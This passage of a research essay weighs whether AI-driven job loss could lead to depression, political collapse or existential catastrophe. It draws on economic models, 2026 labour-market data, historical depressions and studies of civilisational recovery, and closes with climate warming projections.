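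That total is much less certain than the essay suggests. For a rise in American unemployment from 5% to 20%, multiplying Brenner's figure by fifteen gives 600,000 extra deaths a year. The essay's figure of more than a million assumes that the harm builds up the longer unemployment lasts. Brenner's finding is disputed, and other economists have found that American death rates often fall during recessions. A slump that killed a hundred million people would still count as a global catastrophe on the 2008 scale, but survivors could recover from it.

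One commenter objected that the essay bundles economics and politics into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The commenter argued that if AI makes the economy larger, the only possible problem is bad politics, which AI researchers have no special skill in solving. The author replied that associating related ideas is not necessarily wrong, and asked for a response to the claims themselves.

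The commenter is right about the usual meaning of alignment. A perfectly obedient AI system could still put millions of people out of work, and a better training method would not determine who receives the profits. Tax experts and labour lawyers may have more to offer here than computer scientists. But the problem is no smaller or easier to solve for being political. Kulveit and co-authors worry mainly that politics could stop working for people once institutions no longer need them. A government that no longer needed its people might not want to adopt the economists' remedies.

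## What economic models and labour-market data say about the size of the disruption

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, and in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario AI eliminates nearly 40% of jobs. Economists have modelled how changes on that scale would affect output and wages, and their results range from steadily rising wages to a wage collapse during a boom. Employment data to mid-2026 show a much smaller disruption, mostly among young workers.

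### How a task-based model works

Most of these models treat production as a long list of tasks, such as checking an invoice or calming an angry customer. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses such a model to study the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task a human can. In the model, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity. That level rises as computing improves, so machines take over more tasks each year.

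The tasks are complements, which means more of one is worth little without more of the others. A hospital that doubled its scanning capacity but hired no more surgeons could not perform twice as many operations. Whoever does the tasks in short supply therefore earns the most. In Korinek and Suh's view, labour has held this position for the past 200 years because capital (machines, buildings and computers) has been plentiful relative to workers.

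Automation has opposing effects on wages. When plentiful capital takes over a task from scarce workers, output rises, and so does the value of the tasks people still do. But the displaced workers move into those remaining tasks, making labour less scarce, which lowers wages. As automation increases, the second effect overtakes the first. Even then, wages can rise if people build new machines fast enough to keep labour scarce relative to capital. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

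A small example shows the race in numbers. Let *a* be the share of tasks that machines do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With productivity set at 1, and with the degree of complementarity that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their equations reduce to:

*Output = 1 ÷ [a²/K + (1 − a)²/L]*

*Wage = [Output × (1 − a) ÷ L]²*

The table keeps labour at 1 throughout.

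| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 4 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4 | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 75% | 4 | 4.92 | 1.51 | 31% |
| 80% | 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 75% | 6 | 6.40 | 2.56 | 40% |

When automation advances from 60% to 75% of tasks and capital stays at 4, output rises by 23% and the wage falls by 41%. The income of capital owners more than doubles, from 1.44 to 3.41. The same workers share 25% of the tasks instead of 40%, so each of those tasks has 60% more labour. If capital grows by half over the same period, as in the last row, the wage stays at 2.56.

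At 80% automation, labour is no longer scarce. Capital and labour become interchangeable, and the wage falls to what it would be with no automation. Automating more does not lower it further.

### Korinek and Suh's four scenarios

| Scenario | Progress of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Grows about 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output |
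| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | The boom starts sooner | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over a large share quickly and the rest slowly | Capital catches up after the initial burst | Collapse, then recover from around year nine |

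With the paper's parameter values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds in the collapse, from about 1.40 to 0.50. In the two AGI scenarios, it stays at that level while output doubles roughly every four years, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

These two scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines eventually pass. If the supply of harder tasks is instead endless, then with the same parameter values wages keep growing for ever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that share is 9%. A wage collapse can also be temporary, as in the scenario with a bout of automation. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the model for a wider audience, notes that wages may fall even if full automation never arrives.

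Korinek and Suh also model an economy in which production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity after 25. Jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge or priest, can keep wages growing if there are enough of them. Slowing automation would also help workers, but it would reduce output by a growing fraction.

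Nobody is unemployed in any of these scenarios, because wages adjust at once and everyone who wants a job gets one, even at a third of the old pay. In a real labour market, pay adjusts slowly, so much of the fall would probably appear as unemployment. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. A wage collapse does not harm this household, because it gains more from its capital than it loses in pay. The harm to real people would depend on how many owned too little capital to live on, which the model cannot estimate.

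### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less gloomy result about pay. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests that bottleneck work may include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science, and that supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts and the work of judges. He assumes that AI will be able to do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. AI then takes over all the bottleneck work, although people may go on doing some of it alongside AI and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

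A worker's pay then depends on how much computing power the worker saves. If it costs $40 to run an AI system that can do an accountant's hour of work, no employer will pay an accountant more than $40 for that hour. Pay does not fall to zero, because the computing power has other valuable uses. But computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not, so labour's share of total income approaches zero.

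Restrepo argues that total wages would nevertheless be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did in the old economy. A competitive economy already employs people where they add the most, so these workers must earn at least that much outside the zone. The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land or energy, its workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

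Much of the apparent contradiction between Restrepo's result and Korinek and Suh's wage collapse comes from their different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one in which computers do no work. Korinek and Suh start from an economy in which machines already do about 61% of tasks, and wages can fall a long way from there before they reach the level of an economy without machines. In the worked example, the wage after the collapse is 1.00, the same as when machines do nothing. Restrepo's result therefore does not guarantee that people would earn as much as they do today.

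He also describes two ways of getting there. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise along the way, though some groups take temporary pay cuts. If computing power is plentiful and the obstacle is working out how to automate each task, firms adopt each breakthrough immediately. A profession's pay then drops suddenly when firms automate the last task that only its members could do.

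Restrepo's own figures suggest that computing power could be the constraint for some time. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those numbers, the world's capacity would have to grow by a factor of 40,000 to 4 million to match the brains of four billion workers. This estimate is very rough, because AI might do the same work with far less computation than a brain uses.

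### Whether lost wages would cause a depression

In Korinek and Suh's model and in Restrepo's, somebody always buys what the economy produces. Others think the models therefore leave out the main danger, because workers are also customers. The best-known version of this argument is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay written as a memo from June 2028, which its preface calls "a scenario, not a prediction". In it, companies lay off white-collar staff and spend the savings on AI. The former staff buy less, so other companies lose sales and cut their own costs with more AI. By June 2028, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Lenders have begun to doubt that people who used to earn good salaries can repay their mortgages. The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output counted in the national accounts that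 never becomes anyone's spending.

An ordinary recession limits itself because companies that lose sales stop expanding. According to the essay, however, AI spending would continue because it replaces wages. For example, a company might go from spending $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI to spending $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget would quadruple, but its total costs would fall by $15 million.

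*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why companies might replace workers with AI even when the layoffs shrink their own market. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and an AI system does the same job for $30. With the paper's illustrative values, the worker recovers $30 of the lost pay from other work or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the same sector. The sector therefore loses $35 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, the one that automates saves $70 and loses $3.50 in sales, while its nine rivals together lose $31.50.

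Each additional task is harder to hand over to AI. A firm acting alone keeps automating until that difficulty costs it $66.50 per task, but the ten firms' combined profits would be highest if each stopped at $35. When there are very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. Firms would do this even if they knew the result, because each gains by automating regardless of what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a universal basic income would not change this incentive, and that only a tax on automation would correct it.

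The paper finds that firms automate too much, which is a less severe outcome than a depression. Its basic model has one sector, fixed wages, and owners who spend none of their profits in that sector. Firms still automate too much when the paper relaxes the last two assumptions. But each firm makes its choice only once, so layoffs never lead to further layoffs, and the model cannot show that a spiral would occur.

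Several economists rejected the spiral when Citrini's essay became popular. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepted that workers and investors who lost out would spend less. But he saw no reason for total demand to drop, because if AI makes production much cheaper, prices fall and everyone else can afford more. He could think of no technology that had caused a recession by disrupting industries, though the technology boom of the 1990s led to one when it ended. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) adds that rapid progress would produce remarkable new things to buy. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to generalizing from a few exposed software companies to an economy with 160 million workers and 6 million firms. Hospitals, for example, cannot replace nurses in a mid-year budget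 review.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes a longer reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities. Citadel argues that if firms tried to automate white-collar work at that speed, they would bid up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. It also claims that the scenario requires labour income to collapse and owners to spend none of their profits, which has never happened.

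That last claim goes too far, as the earlier example shows. Suppose workers spend 90% of their income and capital owners spend 40%. When the share of tasks done by machines rises from 60% to 75%, output rises 23%, from 4.00 to 4.92. Consumption falls 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73, even though owners spend a good part of their profits. Businesses and governments would have to buy the other 2.20, nearly twice the 1.12 they bought before, or firms would be left with unsold goods.

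Those buyers may well exist. Companies are building data centres, governments can tax profits and pay benefits, and central banks can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing. Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* considers a crash unlikely and argues that governments would know how to deal with one. But *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that rate cuts would be necessary to prevent credit crunches but insufficient, because they cannot create new tasks for people or restore labour's share of income. A lasting depression would require all these remedies to be too small or too late for years.

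Heavy debt is the most likely reason that the losers from AI might cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. Krugman allowed for this exception to his argument but saw no evidence of it. Citrini's scenario depends on such debt, in the form of white-collar workers' mortgages and software companies' loans. So Krugman and Citrini disagree mainly about how much debt the losers would carry.

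The disruption could also come slowly, without a crash. In Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, output per person rose while wages stagnated, a pattern the economic historian Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Allen told the *Financial Times* that he thinks Britain and America have been in another since the early 1970s.

### Which of the four test cases the models can produce

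| Model or scenario | Hard transition | World depression | Global collapse | Lasting exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh: business as usual | No | No | No | No |
| Korinek and Suh: bout of automation | Yes, as low pay instead of unemployment | No | No | No |
| Korinek and Suh: AGI scenarios | Yes, as an early stage | No | No | The economic part only |
| Restrepo | Yes, if breakthroughs come suddenly | No | No | The economic part only, with wages preserved |
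| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Yes, if displaced workers recover little income | Not without a spiral that the model omits | No | No |
| Citrini Research | Yes, in America | Possibly, as a later stage | No | No |

The models in the first four rows are built so that automation never reduces output, which rules out a world depression from the start. Citrini's scenario comes closer, but it describes an American crisis that has lasted two years, well short of a decade-long slump in world output.

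The global collapse column is empty for a similar reason. In a standard model, courts enforce every contract and factories run whenever there is labour and capital to run them. No government falls and no country goes to war, however low wages go. Korinek and Suh's simulations therefore cannot produce a collapse, and the absence of one in their results is no evidence that a real society could survive a two-thirds cut in pay. The models can indicate how large the economic shock might be, but judging whether states would withstand it requires history and political science.

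For lasting exclusion, the models supply one premise, a labour share near zero, but permanent loss of political influence requires a further argument.

### What payroll records show

The most detailed employment evidence comes from ADP, the largest American payroll processor. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP's records for millions of workers up to June 2026. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, they matched employment in each occupation to measures of how much AI already affects or could affect that occupation's work. They then compared employment trends in more and less exposed occupations for different age groups.

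They found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

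The 19% figure is a relative gap between more and less exposed young workers. If jobs for the less exposed group had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that jobs for the more exposed group had fallen by about 11%. The comparison can also exaggerate the damage. If a graduate becomes a nurse because no one is hiring junior programmers, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, which widens the gap even though the graduate has a job. It would also miss any harm that AI did to both groups equally.

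The cause is also in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, although Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had tried to control for other economic shocks. SIEPR dates the effects found in the other studies from 2022. Either AI or interest rates could explain that timing, because the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply that year and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Interest rates less easily explain why experienced workers in the same occupations fared better, unless companies that cut back stop hiring beginners first.

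There is less evidence on adoption. GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), a news item about the payroll study, reports that nearly half of American workers now use AI on the job and that employment has grown by about 6% since late 2022, including in the most exposed occupations. Citadel's reply in February cited survey data in which daily use at work was "unexpectedly stable". It also cited an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers from the year before. Wide use can coexist with few layoffs because workers who use AI every day may still be in no danger of losing their jobs.

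Some companies do attribute large job cuts to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which dismissed nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. They also report more than 100,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2025, with AI named as a main reason in over half the cases. Executives may prefer to blame AI for layoffs they made because they had hired too many people. Even if AI caused all 100,000 layoffs, they would amount to less than 0.1% of American workers.

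### How this compares with a hard transition

If American unemployment rose from 5% to the 10 to 15% of a hard transition, another 8 to 16 million people would be out of work, using Albrecht's figure of 160 million workers. If 5 million people aged 22 to 25 would have worked in exposed occupations without the gap, a 19% shortfall is 950,000 jobs, or 0.6% of all workers. Even if none of those 950,000 people had found other work, the increase in unemployment would be about an eighth to a seventeenth of the increase in a hard transition in the United States alone.

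Forecasts of a larger effect do not necessarily imply a hard transition either. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will add much to productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. That is 16 million American jobs, or 1.6 million a year. If each displaced worker took a year to find a new job, unemployment would rise by about one percentage point. If the same jobs disappeared within two years, unemployment would rise by about five points and reach the lower end of the hard transition. The rise in unemployment therefore depends as much on the speed of displacement and the time it takes to find new work as on the number of jobs lost.

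Data through June 2026 cannot rule out such an acceleration. In Citrini's scenario, too, the headline unemployment rate stays fairly stable through 2026, and the crash comes in November 2027. The current data are consistent both with AI's effects staying small and with the early stage of a much larger disruption.

### The July 2026 statement

This uncertainty is the main reason for "We Must Act Now", a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed and released on 13 July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) names Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates and, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek was also on leave at Anthropic.

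The four-sentence statement warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster, with risks that include large-scale job displacement and opportunities that include major gains in living standards. The last sentence, which MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces in full, calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

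The four-sentence statement does not mention extinction, collapse or existential risk. It gives no probability or estimate of job losses, and it calls for preparation without proposing a particular law or tax, so economists who expect very different outcomes could agree on its wording. Acemoglu signed it while expecting 10% displacement over a decade, and Korinek helped to organise it after publishing scenarios in which wages fall by nearly two-thirds. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists a month before the statement, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain.

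## What past depressions and collapses show about severity and recovery

Economists' models assume that courts and governments keep working however far wages fall. Past economic collapses provide a rough test of that assumption, because several countries have lost a quarter or more of their output within a decade. Most of them kept a working state, but some became dictatorships, including Germany, which then started the Second World War. There is much less evidence about whether civilisation would rebuild after a worldwide collapse, since there has never been one.

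### The Great Depression and the post-Soviet slump

World output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. That matches the depth of the world depression in the four test cases, but output recovered well within a decade. The United States had one of the worst slumps of the period. Russia's slump after 1990 was deeper, lasted longer and killed far more people.

| | United States from 1929 | Russia from 1990 |
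|---|---|---|
| Fall in output | More than a quarter by 1933 | About 40% by 1998 |
| Peak unemployment | About 25% | About 13%, with many more people working unpaid or on short hours |
| Deaths | Overall death rates fell, though suicides rose | 2.5 to 3 million more adult deaths than expected over ten years |
| Political outcome | Democracy survived | The Soviet Union broke up, and Russia's weak democracy later gave way to autocracy |
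| Output back at its old level | 1936 | About 2007 |

The Russian output figures are less reliable. Soviet factories made many goods that nobody wanted, so part of the measured fall in output did people little harm.

Deaths do not rise and fall with unemployment. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux reported in 2009 that American life expectancy rose during the worst years of the Depression. Harvey Brenner's rule linking unemployment to deaths fails badly for this period. American unemployment rose by about 22 percentage points between 1929 and 1933, which under his rule would have raised mortality by 44%.

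Male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. Tamara Men and colleagues estimated the extra deaths in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. Heavy drinking probably explains many of these deaths, but people had also lost savings, medical care and the institutions that had organised their lives. Losing work can be deadly in richer countries too. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites research by O'Brien and colleagues that links exposure to automation with deaths from suicide and drug overdose. The link appeared weaker where unemployment insurance was more generous.

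Russia's experience is poor evidence that a slump can destroy a state, because the Soviet Union broke up before most of the slump happened. The break-up also deepened the slump by separating factories from suppliers in what were now foreign countries. Russia still did not suffer a full social collapse. Power stations and railways kept running, and households grew much of their own food.

The economic damage also did not determine what kind of government followed. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania lost a third or more of their output too, and all three became stable democracies. Wars in Chechnya and Tajikistan killed tens of thousands of people, but nobody used a nuclear weapon, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

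### How voters and protesters react

Two countries are too few to establish a general pattern. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied 827 elections and 103 banking crises in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. From 1919 onwards, where they could classify extremist parties, the far right's average vote rose from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after. Once they allowed for growth and inflation, the increase was about 30% of the original vote, enough to take a party from 6% to nearly 8%. The far left made no comparable gain.

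Governing also became harder. In crises since 1950, governing parties lost about four percentage points of the vote, and on average one extra party entered parliament. In crises since 1919, general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to just under three. But ten years after a crisis, nearly all the electoral measures had returned to their pre-crisis levels.

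Funke and colleagues found no similar shift after ordinary recessions, or even after very deep ones that left the banks intact. If this holds for AI, the political effects of layoffs would depend largely on whether people could still repay their debts. In Citrini's scenario, laid-off professionals default on their mortgages, which could cause a banking crisis and the political shift that tends to follow one. Layoffs that left banks sound might have milder effects, at least while people expected to find other work.

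Unrest has also been more common when governments cut spending. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth counted demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 such incidents a year when public spending was rising, 2.7 when it was cut by more than 3% of GDP, and about four when the cuts reached 5% of GDP. Tax rises had little effect on the number of incidents.

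A shrinking economy had a smaller effect than spending cuts. For a country of 10 million people whose output falls by 2% while its government cuts spending by 1% of GDP, their model predicts about 0.11 incidents a year. If output falls by 10% with the same spending cuts, the prediction rises to 0.27. If output falls by only 2% but the government cuts spending by 10% of GDP, it rises to 0.72.

A bad economy might cause both unrest and budget cuts, so Ponticelli and Voth also estimated the effect of cuts on unrest using only the cuts predicted by neighbouring countries' earlier budgets. This estimate was about ten times larger, which supports a causal link but leaves its size very uncertain. They found the link only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protest.

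A government that depended on wage taxes would be tempted to cut spending just as AI was putting people out of work. These results suggest that maintaining benefits would prevent a good deal of unrest. They also show that a state can survive a good deal of it. Italy had 38 incidents in 1947, the most for any country in a single year of the data, and remained a democracy. Germany had five attempts to overthrow the government in 1923, and its republic lasted another ten years.

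### From depression to dictatorship and world war

Germany's later history is the best argument for calling a depression an existential risk factor. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in 1930, more than 30% in both elections of 1932 and over 40% in March 1933. By early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work, and Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had responded to the slump with deep spending cuts. Hitler took office in January 1933, rebuilt the army and started a war that killed roughly 70 million people, or about 3% of humanity. That makes the war a global catastrophe on the 2008 scale, though it falls below the forecasters' threshold of one-tenth of humanity.

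The Depression was only one of several causes of the collapse of German democracy. The United States and Canada lost at least as much of their output as Germany and stayed democratic. Germany's republic was 14 years old when it fell, and many of its citizens associated it with defeat in the First World War and with the hyperinflation that wiped out their savings. Hitler also needed conservative politicians to make him chancellor, because his party never won a majority in a free election. Italy's fascists had taken power in 1922, long before the Depression.

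Ord's formula can be used to estimate how much a depression could add to existential risk by making war more likely. He thinks great-power war contributes 1.7 percentage points of existential risk. Suppose a world depression has a 20% chance of happening and would make such a war 50% more likely. It would then add 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.7, or 0.17 percentage points. The 50% is a guess, and a single world war that followed a depression is too little evidence to measure the effect. But no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, and a war of that kind would now involve countries that own most of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads.

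### Research on AI, job loss and political violence

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues in *Beyond Misuse* (2026) that AI is creating the conditions in which political violence has historically begun. AI may displace workers faster than retraining and benefits can adapt, leaving people to believe that nobody will help them. They may also find no one to blame, because no executive chose to harm them specifically. He expects some of their anger to fall on more visible targets, such as company bosses, data centres and the local politicians who approve them.

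His main precedent is the Luddites, skilled English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. Such violence seems to have declined in later decades as regulation and welfare improved, though historians disagree about the record.

The press has linked this argument to mass unemployment. Wilkins quoted Veilleux-Lepage's paper in *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis, Will the Public Explode Into Violence?*, and The National (2026) interviewed him, so neither article is independent evidence. The paper is theoretical, and Veilleux-Lepage does not test his argument against a representative dataset or predict how much violence to expect. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people share these anxieties while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them.

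His two opening examples do not involve job loss either. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and investigators found writings in which he warned of human extinction. Four days earlier, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

Surveys so far show little sign of an authoritarian turn against automation. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes an experiment by Leonardo Baccini and co-authors in which 3,500 Americans read about a company laying off 1,000 people. Respondents wanted politicians to act whether the cause was automation or a move overseas, but only the move overseas made them more likely to want a leader willing to use force or ignore the rules. This is some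 reason to doubt that AI layoffs would repeat the politics of the 1930s, unless a politician persuaded voters that foreigners were responsible. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, also start from the observation that AI is not yet a strongly polarising issue.

People may withdraw from politics, which would be closer to gradual disempowerment than to revolution. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports on survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, in most of which the prevailing view is that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who hold this view are less satisfied with democracy and take less part in political debate. The researchers concluded that the belief causes the dissatisfaction, according to the University of Vienna's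 *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*.

The public is more worried about revolt than this research suggests it should be. *1 in 5 Brits think AI layoffs could trigger civil unrest* (Page, 2026) reports a King's College London survey in which more than a fifth of respondents thought AI could eliminate jobs quickly enough to cause unrest. The survey measures what people fear, and the respondents have no special knowledge of how likely unrest is.

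### Whether survivors of a collapse would live

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez examined part of the question of recovery. She asked whether three increasingly severe catastrophes would each cause humanity to die out within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
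|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess is that the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not. Survivors of the milder catastrophes could live on stored food for one to ten years while they learned to farm, fish or hunt.

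The survivors would also live in scattered groups, and humanity would die out only if every group did. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the probability of extinction is *pⁿ*. If eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the probability of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000 instead, the probability is 45%, though Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups that large.

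The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as she recognises. A 5% chance of a shared disaster that killed every group, such as an engineered pandemic, would make the probability of extinction at least 5%, no matter how many groups there were.

A collapse caused by AI-driven economic disruption would begin under better conditions than even Rodriguez's mildest case. Job losses leave roads, power stations and libraries intact and, at first, nearly everyone alive. Rodriguez finds it hard to imagine four billion people failing to keep food, water and power systems running somewhere, although some of the researchers she consulted were less optimistic. An economic collapse would therefore probably need a war or a pandemic to bring humanity close to extinction.

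### Whether they would rebuild

Survivors might still remain subsistence farmers forever. Rodriguez explicitly left permanent stagnation out of her 2020 analysis. She discussed recovery more fully in a later interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Wiblin and Harris (2021) summarise her as finding that the odds of rebuilding are better than people expect. As few as 300 survivors might eventually restore the population.

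Population regrowth could still take centuries or millennia. If 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would need about 930 years to reach eight billion. At 0.1% a year, which is nearer to growth before industrialisation, it would take about 9,200 years. Such slow growth would delay recovery but not prevent it, provided that no second disaster interrupted it.

Researchers disagree more about whether people would still know how to live and build. Rodriguez cites European expeditions whose members starved where local people thrived, because the explorers didn't know how to find food there. Most city dwellers might do no better. But she estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and supplies they need. Industrial knowledge would be harder to preserve than farming knowledge because it is divided among millions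 of specialists. Written records would help, and survivors could take apart and study machines.

Survivors of a collapse would also find less coal near the surface than the first industrialists did. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill says he thinks civilisation would probably recover, but he worries about the loss of easily reached fossil fuels because a second industrial revolution might depend on them. Survivors could partly replace coal with charcoal and water power, and they could salvage metal from ruined cities instead of smelting ore. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to industrialise, since every country that has done so had access to fossil fuels, whether domestic or imported.

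Past recoveries may be a poor guide to future ones, mainly because of modern weapons. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of collapse, Luke Kemp argues that the fall of an ancient state often left ordinary people better off, because they escaped its taxes and wars and could still farm. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because most people now depend on distant suppliers for food and failing states would have nuclear and biological weapons. His point about weapons suggests that the greatest danger may come from what governments do while they are collapsing.

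### Where the historical record runs out

In every past recovery from a depression, employers and governments still needed people. American employers began hiring again after 1933, and after 1940 the army and the arms factories took on most of those still unemployed. Russia's oil companies still needed drillers, and its government still needed soldiers and taxpayers. If AI could do nearly all of that work, output could return to its old level without bringing the jobs back. *Why They Disagree* records two speakers arguing against relying on history because, although earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, AI affects so many kinds of work that it may not. This is a prediction about AI that past depressions can neither confirm nor refute.

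Past collapses also left other countries able to help. Russia could sell oil and gas to countries with working economies, borrow from international lenders and import food. Rodriguez expects that the areas that suffered least might eventually provide such help after a worldwide failure, because it is hard to devise a catastrophe that damages every region equally.

Even a perfect record of regional recovery could not rule out a small chance that a society would not recover. Suppose historians identified 50 independent collapses and people rebuilt after every one. By a standard statistical rule, which divides three by the number of cases, the true rate of failed recovery could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 recoveries without a failure, all in societies that resemble ours.

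## How severe climate change could become

No civilisation has lived through 3°C of global warming, so there is as little historical evidence here as there is for AI. But scientists understand how burning fossil fuels warms the planet far better than anyone understands how AI will affect employment. They are less certain how much economic output and how many lives a given amount of warming would cost, and less certain still whether those losses would lead to war or collapse.

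### From emissions to temperature

Each year the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' climate plans with their agreed temperature goals. UNEP's latest estimate is that people released greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as the year before (Mail & Guardian, *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target*, 2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, about half the rate of the previous 25 years.

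Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide that people have ever released, so the temperature would keep rising even if emissions stayed level. UNEP estimates that five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes in total, would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

This rule gives a quick check on the detailed models. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C since pre-industrial times (Daily Sabah, *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*). *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) describes the new emissions paths that climate modellers will use for the next major UN assessment. If governments kept their 2025 policies unchanged, the world would emit 2,814 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100. At 0.1°C per 200 billion tonnes, that would add another 1.4°C, for a total of 2.8°C. Hausfather's climate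 model gives 2.9°C.

Other recent projections are close to this.

| Projection for 2100 | Current policies | Climate pledges met | Net-zero targets also met |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C | 2.1°C |
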